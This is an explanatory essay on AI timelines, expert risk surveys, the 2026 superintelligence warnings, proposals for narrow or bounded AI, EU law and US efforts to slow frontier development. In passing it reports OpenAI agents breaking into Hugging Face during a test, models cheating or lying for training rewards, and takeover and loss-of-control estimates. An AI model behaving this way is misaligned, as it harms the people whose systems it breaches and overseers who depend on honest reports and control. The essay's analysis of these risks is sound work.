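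The question covered both extinction and futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of what happens to them, so a respondent who thinks extinction very unlikely could still answer 10%. People often quote the median as if it referred only to extinction. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, told TVW that the typical view is about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all".

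The Forecasting Research Institute questions a standing panel of experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record at predicting world events) and later scores their accuracy, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. In April and May 2026, the panel's median estimate was an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI does arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. If half of the 80% falls before 2050, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%.

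### What counts as human-level

People disagree about dates partly because they define AGI differently. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of them thought AGI already existed. Cybernews had defined it as a system that matches a well-trained person at a wide range of mental tasks, including some it wasn't originally trained for. Under the forecasting panel's definition, AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

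| Who answered | What would count | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernews respondents | Matches a well-trained person at a wide range of mental tasks | 22.3% say it exists |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| AI Impacts respondents | Does every task better and more cheaply than workers | Even odds by 2042 |
| Forecasting panel's experts | Beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
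| AI Impacts respondents | Could automate every occupation | Even odds by 2098 |

Definitions can't explain the 56-year gap between the two AI Impacts dates, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Researchers seem to answer differently when they picture a surgeon or a plumber than when they picture "tasks" in general, though AI Impacts says the reason is unclear. Any single date from the survey is therefore less reliable than it looks.

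Analysts also had to combine the answers. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts fitted a curve to each set and then merged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that both steps require judgement. Suppose three researchers are certain that human-level AI will arrive in 2030, 2032 and 2100 respectively. The average of their dates is 2054, but the average of their probabilities passes 50% in 2032.

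A forecast on a narrow question can stop measuring what people want to know. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the predicted date for "weakly general AI" moved later between 2025 and July 2026, while models improved quickly. The question requires a single system to pass several specific tests, including a text-only Turing test and an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, so the date may depend partly on when somebody chooses to run those tests.

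How people define AGI also affects what they say is missing. In the Cybernews survey, 52.4% of researchers thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19.4% were confident that current methods were enough. Even so, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third found it somewhat plausible. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of respondents to what is probably the same survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced models.

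### The warnings of September

Most of the public warnings of 2026 came after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. In early September, Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the developers of these systems sincerely think AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). He is well placed to report what his colleagues believe, but his account is not separate evidence that they are right.

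Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano responded that he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Christiano helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible, led AI safety work at a US government institute, and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board that month.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower development and for outside evaluators to examine models. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Amodei wanted companies and countries to slow down together, so the essay didn't commit Anthropic to stopping alone. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks Amodei's proposal asks too little. He says the companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate and could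 simply stop, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Amodei published a second essay, on legislation, around the beginning of December.

More than 20 researchers published a joint paper on 28 September. They included neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity. They argued that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, with years of progress happening in months or less. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) lists the dangers they saw: AI outpacing society's ability to adapt, people losing control of it, and weaker checks on power.

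The paper was much more conditional than the headlines about it. As Olson (2026) explains in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, it called an intelligence explosion far from certain and gave reasons it might not happen, including shortages of computing power, work that resists automation, diminishing returns and slow training runs. Extrapolations put the automation of months-long research projects in mid-2028, but the paper called them tentative. It was firmer about preparation, arguing that governments would have little time to act once an intelligence explosion had begun. Some of its evidence was Anthropic's own count of how much research its models do with light supervision.

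### The warnings of November

After METR published its findings on Anthropic, several forecasters brought their dates forward. The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within two years. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the group's forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

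They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, limited to runs that match METR's speed-up | February 2027 |
| A straight-line extension of recent gains in AI's judgement about research | July or September 2027 |
| An extension of Anthropic's figures on how much work AI automates | Late 2027 |
| An extension of the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

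The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because all of these methods rely on data about Anthropic, much of it from Anthropic. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model had assigned a probability of under 4% to a speed-up as large as the one they infer from METR. They looked for what the model had got wrong and reached no strong conclusion, then used a filtered version of the same model for one of their new dates. They admit this and invite corrections.

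The group has also changed direction before. In January 2026 it moved its dates later, and the risk expert Malcolm Murray said many others had done the same once they saw how jagged AI's performance was (Irish Examiner, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*). By April the dates were moving earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Some of the change came from new measurements by METR. Because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, he had also cut the time horizon he thought such a system would need from three years to one. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that it's unclear whether any particular horizon corresponds to automated coding.

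In a November interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow. He thought the risk of an AI takeover in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if companies pressed ahead without precautions that slowed them down (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*). *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) collects lectures in which he compares the risk to a coin flip if people build AI as fast as they can. One-third times one-half is about 17%, so the figures are roughly consistent. He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI's board, and hopes that people will do better than the coin flip.

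He expects trouble partly because training rewards high scores. Models increasingly cheat or lie to get them, and penalising this sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. He doesn't think any single current approach has more than a 50% chance of letting people control a superintelligence.

Mother Jones quoted Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". "Naively" is an important qualification. She fears that such systems could easily overpower humanity, but only "if we go through this feedback loop", and she called for far more and better evidence.

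Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and that people could lose control of systems that improve themselves. He believed a good future was possible but probably required the whole industry to change course. According to Common Dreams, Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with most of this but pointed out that Wang hadn't offered to have Meta slow down or stop.

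### The sceptics

Yann LeCun thinks language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence, because predicting text doesn't teach a system how the physical world behaves or what its actions will cause. He thinks a system built on different principles might get there. If he is right, language models will stall on physical work and unfamiliar situations. Their recent gains at controlling simulated robots are some evidence against his view, though far from conclusive.

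Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks need to be combined with explicit rules and symbols before they can reason reliably. He doubts that AGI is close, but he is still worried about AI and has campaigned for regulation because unreliable systems can do a lot of harm.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, by contrast, compare AI with electricity and the internet in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that a new method has to become a product and firms then have to reorganise their work around it, which takes decades even when the underlying technology improves quickly. They think organisations will keep control through ordinary means such as audits, restricted permissions and security, and that policies designed to prevent superintelligence could concentrate power in a few hands. The slow spread of AI through American firms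 fits their argument well. The argument is weaker for harm that doesn't depend on adoption. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during their developer's own test.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts much of what alarmed researchers say about AI's importance. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he and Kokotajlo disagree about whether better software alone can produce enormous progress with a fixed stock of chips and data. Erdil puts the chance of this over the next three years at 10% to 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Both thought that even a 10% to 20% chance was high enough to need a serious plan, though Erdil considers it too early to pause. His median date for full automation is 2040.

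Karthik Tadepalli largely confirmed METR's findings when they came out, then became less comfortable with his own position. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he objects that METR's report covers only AI research. Turning an AI that excels at AI research into one that surpasses experts in every field might require data from medicine, law or business that nobody can collect quickly. People who expect a long wait have usually doubted this step, and METR's report contains no evidence about it. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains some of Anthropic's acceleration.

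Patel moved the other way. He had argued for a year and a half that models' inability to learn on the job limits their usefulness. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still holds that view but expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) approves of earlier forecasts but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He puts the chance of a system that fully automates AI research that year at somewhat under 50%.

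In March 2025, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told Fortune (2025) that company leaders might be too optimistic about how soon human-level AI will arrive. He still saw reason to prepare, arguing that people would put some time into planning if there were a chance of aliens arriving by 2030.

### Who gets asked, and who knows whom

The way experts are selected can skew the results. Only one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts contacted answered, and nobody knows whether worried people were more likely to reply. The problem is clearer in the nonprofit Palisade Research's interviews with 12 current and former staff of leading AI companies. Irving put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda put it at 10% or more, a figure he finds absurdly high. Palisade says that it recruited through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to agree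 to an interview, and that safety teams are over-represented.

People on both sides have money at stake. Warnings about superintelligence can make a company's product sound powerful to investors, and rules written for that danger may burden smaller rivals more than the company itself. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that viewers should be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Jensen Huang, who dismissed Hinton's 10% estimate as "not grounded on science", co-founded Nvidia, whose chip sales would fall in a slowdown (Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026)). LeCun left Meta to start a company that builds an alternative to language models. Staff at safety nonprofits usually took their jobs because they were already worried.

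Huang has a point about the number. Hinton told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it", but that 10% within a decade seemed not unreasonable. There is no past frequency from which to calculate such a risk, but Huang's confidence that the risk is low has no better basis.

The November warnings also represent far fewer independent judgements than their number suggests. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest influence on their new dates. Cotra works at METR and is married to Christiano. Hinton used to suggest that AI might outsmart people within ten years, but after hearing Christiano's lectures he prepared to brief EU leaders on a timeline of 18 months. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, explains in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that he was already shortening his timeline when the same interview pushed him further. These people may all be right,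 and relying on a better-informed colleague is often sensible, but a good deal rests on one report about one company whose key evidence the public can't see.

METR's staff have similar ties. One co-author of the Anthropic report received a job offer from the company during the project and turned it down. METR says it would now require someone in that position to step aside.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

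Forecasters have a record that outsiders can check, at least over short periods:

| Forecast | What forecasters expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Gold medal at the International Math Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters) | July 2025 |
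| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Most of these comparisons come from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The Olympiad figure comes from *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page by the campaigners at If Anyone Builds It, who had reason to choose a striking forecasting error. Todd includes his own errors. He expected a score of 32% on the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2026, but the best model had 94% by September. Company leaders were the main group that erred towards optimism. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

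Researchers' forecasts were furthest off in math. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous unsolved problem, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium problems, in about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, though fully checking the solution may take years. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had predicted rapid progress of this kind in July 2025, and Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

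Researchers haven't always erred in the same direction. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked 12 milestones from an earlier AI Impacts survey and found that the experts had predicted six too early and six too late, mostly by small margins. The run of underestimates has come since reasoning models appeared, and Todd thinks many forecasters, himself included, half expected progress to return to its old pace.

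Forecasters have been much more accurate about AI's effects than about its abilities. Most expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Forecasts of an AI takeover or full automation depend on both abilities and effects, and nobody can check them yet.

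## Could the benefits be had from narrow systems alone?

Most people who want to restrict general AI want to keep AI's benefits in medicine, science and office work but give up some of the features that make general systems dangerous, such as the freedom to act without supervision. They disagree about which features to give up. Few would limit developers to narrow programs like the chess engine Stockfish.

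### Four proposals

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that researchers pictured advanced AI as a single mind with goals, while engineers build systems that perform tasks. He calls these systems services. A firm that wants a better battery might use one service to search the chemistry literature, another to simulate materials and another to plan laboratory tests, with its engineers choosing among the results. Developing a new service also consists of tasks, so AI can automate that too. For Drexler, a collection of services that can produce any missing service amounts to general intelligence, and agents are one of the many things it can produce.

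Drexler's slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019) describe the model as "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", and it doesn't forbid anything. Alexander (2019), in *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, raises the worry that criminals could misuse the services even if none of them went rogue. Bounded services also wouldn't necessarily slow progress. Shah (2019), in a summary called *Reframing Superintelligence*, explains that automated research could set off an intelligence explosion before anyone built a single general agent.

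In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, asks governments to "close the gates" by law to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers could still build systems that are strong in one or two of these. For example, AlphaFold is extremely good at its task but neither general nor autonomous, and a self-driving car acts by itself but only drives. Aguirre would limit general capability to about the human level, and allow more later if people had strong safety guarantees and had debated the question worldwide.

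*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors, proposes a general AI, called "Scientist AI", that explains the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories that fit the evidence, and another would use them to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. A chemist could ask which of ten molecules is most likely to work as a drug. Companies could also use it as a guardrail on AI agents. Before an agent made a payment, for instance, software would get the Scientist AI's estimate of how likely the payment was to cause serious harm, and block it if the probability was above 1 in 10,000. This only works if the probabilities are accurate, which is hard to check for kinds of harm that have never happened.

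In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Superintelligence Statement, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support (Future of Life Institute, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon signed it (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It had more than 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

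The proposals give different answers about an agent like Claude Fable 5.2, which spent eight days building an operating system with copies of itself:

| Proposal | What developers could still build | An agent that builds an operating system by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler's services | Any service, including agents | Allowed |
| Aguirre's gates | Systems strong in one or two of autonomy, generality and intelligence | Probably forbidden |
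| Scientist AI | Broad systems that explain and predict | Not forbidden, but developers would choose a safer kind of system |
| Superintelligence Statement | Anything short of superintelligence | Allowed |

Even Aguirre's rule would allow a general chatbot without much autonomy, so all four proposals would allow some general systems. The case for narrow systems alone therefore has to depend on how well those systems do the work.

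### Proteins, Olympiad problems and medical exams

AlphaFold is the best example of what specialisation can achieve. In a 2020 contest to predict protein shapes, its typical error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, and the next best team's was 2.8. DeepMind later published predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins. The task suited a narrow system unusually well because it had three advantages that most work lacks. Biologists had spent decades collecting about 170,000 structures to learn from, anyone could measure how far a prediction was from the truth, and the developers built knowledge of molecular geometry into the network.

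Competition math began the same way. In 2024, two specialised DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and AlphaProof took three days to solve one of them, while human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours for all six. AlphaGeometry solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds, but neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the math of counting and arrangement.

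A year later, a version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each scored 35 points, exactly enough for gold. Both were general reasoning models that read the problems in English and finished within the time limit. Google had given its model extra training on math and some general hints about Olympiad problems, so it was partly specialised. Aristotle, a specialised math system from the company Harmonic, also solved five of the six problems and produced proofs that a computer could check. The general models' results showed that a developer no longer needed a separate math system to reach this level.

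Medicine allows a closer comparison, because many developers report scores on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam:

| Model | Kind | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BioMedLM (2022) | Small model, trained only on biomedical papers | 50.3% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights (2025) | General | About 75% |
| MedGemma, 27 billion weights (2025) | The same model with medical training | About 88% |
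| Med-PaLM 2 (2023) | General model with medical training | 86.5% |
| GPT-4 with elaborate prompts (2023) | General | 90.2% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | General | About 96% |

Medical training halved the errors of the 27-billion-weight model, so specialising helps when the size stays the same. But GPT-5, which has no separate medical version, made about a third as many errors as MedGemma. MedGemma and Med-PaLM 2 also began as general models, as YouTube's recommender did. The only model in the table that learned from medical text alone did worst, but it had 2.7 billion weights, so the result doesn't rule out that a large, purely medical model could do well.

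In late 2025, a team led by Krithik Vishwanath compared GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with two products made for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general models did better on a 1,000-item test of medical knowledge and the quality of advice. Half of the items came from HealthBench, which OpenAI wrote, so they may favour GPT-5. The test involved no real patients, and a hospital might still prefer a product that cites its sources.

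A world with only narrow systems would therefore keep AlphaFold and probably most weather forecasting, but on this evidence it would lose some accuracy in medicine and much of the convenience of a single assistant. A world that followed Aguirre's rule would lose much less, because answering a doctor's question takes breadth and knowledge but hardly any autonomy.

### Why developers choose general systems

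General models are also cheaper per kind of work. Suppose a general model costs $1 billion to train and can do 1,000 kinds of work, while a narrow system for each kind costs $5 million. The narrow systems would cost $5 billion in total, and nobody would build one for a task that only a few hundred people need done.

Competition adds to the pressure. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, an opinion piece, argues that AI companies spend heavily on models few customers can fully use because they believe the first self-improving model will put its owner permanently ahead. The writer doubts the lead would last, since rivals have repeatedly caught up. The spending also means companies need more revenue, which pushes them to sell their models to every industry.

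*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues that limiting AI to giving advice would make it less useful and less profitable. A tool answers a question and waits for a person to act, while an agent can choose what to look up next, run an experiment and learn from the result, so Gwern expects agents to become more intelligent. Agents can also save time. If a job has 100 steps that take the AI one minute each, and a person needs five minutes to approve each step, the job takes ten hours with approvals and under two without.

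The usual reply is that most of a language model's ability comes from learning to predict a fixed collection of text, which requires no agency, so a company could sell a broad predictor that takes no actions. Developers started roughly this way. They then added tools, partly because customers wanted them, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?* from If Anyone Builds It. Much of the progress in reasoning models since late 2024 has come from reinforcement learning.

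A broad predictor is also easy to turn into an agent:

1. A program describes the goal and asks the model what a skilled person would do next.
2. The program carries out the answer, for example by running a command.
3. It adds the result to the description and asks again.

A few dozen lines of code are enough for this, so the Scientist AI proposal would need rules about how people use the system as well as how developers train it.

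Drexler later reviewed his forecast in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* and found that his abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models were unlike anything he had expected. Companies do divide work among agents with bounded jobs, but those agents are often copies of the same general model, and their limits come from the instructions and permissions people give them. People can change these in seconds, whereas engineers would have to rebuild a film recommender before it could do another job.

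### How European law tells the two apart

The EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models as a separate category, defining one as a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition is close to the everyday meaning but hard to apply, so the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines add a more concrete test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

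Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. For GPT-3's weights and training tokens, that gives:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10²³

GPT-3 would therefore count as general-purpose. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", meaning that its failures could do harm on a very large scale. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3 has 405 billion weights and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must test it for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, but can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk.

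The Act regulates narrow systems mainly by their use. It imposes few requirements on software that ranks films for a viewer. If an employer uses similar software to rank job applicants, the system counts as high-risk, and the law requires measures such as risk management, records of what the system did and human oversight. The method might be identical, but a bad ranking could deny someone a job. The same rules would apply if the employer used a general chatbot for the ranking, and other rules would apply to the chatbot's developer.

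Recommenders on social media and video-sharing apps come under another law, the Digital Services Act. It covers platforms that carry their users' material, so it doesn't apply to a streaming service that shows only licensed films. A video app with 60 million monthly users in the EU must explain the main factors behind its rankings, offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on a profile of the user, and assess each year whether its system contributes to harms such as the spread of illegal content. If it earned €10 billion a year worldwide and broke the rules, it could be fined up to 6% of that, or €600 million. An app with five million users would also have to explain its rankings, but the other two duties apply only to apps with at least 45 million.

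### Why computing power is a poor measure of generality

By published estimates, training AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, took more than 10²³ operations, roughly as many as training GPT-3 did. AlphaGo Zero plays only Go. The guidelines don't classify it as general-purpose because it doesn't generate language or pictures, so in this case the kind of output separates narrow from general.

The computation needed for a given ability also keeps falling. Epoch AI has estimated that it halves about every eight months for language models. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using only 10²⁴ a little over two years later. The new model would fall well below the line but be no less general or risky. Training computation also doesn't account for the tools a company connects to the model.

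A developer can calculate computing power before training starts, but can't run benchmarks until the model exists. The threshold therefore makes sense as a trigger for closer inspection, and the Commission can change it or designate a model that falls below it.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes basing shared standards on a different measure, perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. Perplexity tracks ability more closely than computing power does. But reinforcement learning can make a model better at finishing tasks without making it better at predicting text, which is probably why OpenAI wants to use other tests alongside perplexity.

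A legal ban on superintelligence would need a definition too. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that regulators would have to decide when improvements across many abilities had gone too far. The best models are much better at some things than others, so a rule based on "most functions" would depend on which functions the regulator counted.

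### Efforts to slow general AI

Current efforts in the United States concern how fast companies build general systems, and none would steer them towards narrow ones. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that in September the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that relies on voluntary measures such as internal and outside auditors. Trump encourages the industry to police itself. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) report in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said "we can't pause" because China won't.

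Three AI bills were before the Senate in September, and senators expected none of them to advance, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Kennedy's bill would require a way to shut AI systems down, and Josh Hawley's deals with safety. Bernie Sanders's bill, the strictest, would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). It would also require companies to suspend work on advanced AI until regulators had set safety requirements, and executives who broke the law could go to prison for decades.

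The companies have slowed some of their own work. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with progress on security. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Eleven days before the announcement, Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion by selling shares. Both companies released new frontier models in November.

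In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first. He asks instead for laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside each company. He also proposes making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, though they could use it for safety work during that time.

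His last proposal is to block models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he prefers this to limits on computing power but gives no values for the thresholds.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much time these measures would buy:

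| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because research would continue, though Lifland suspects this is a slight underestimate. All these figures are middle values from very wide ranges, and the model that produced them did not predict METR's findings about Anthropic. The figures are also based on the assumption that the waiting period starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small.

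Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to build superintelligence safely. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slower development, longer than America's lead over China. He therefore wants an immediate pause in AI research, then an attempt to negotiate an international agreement. He would also limit the computing power companies use for AI research, which avoids having to judge how capable or safe each model is.

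In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi supports independent evaluators but reports that companies have not given them the full access employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that required risk reports would restrain a company determined to game them.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of each house, so they would still need many Republican votes. Sanders plans to reintroduce his ban in January. Democratic leaders have not yet agreed on whether to create a special committee on AI, and some incoming committee heads are lobbying against one in the House because it would take work from their own committees.
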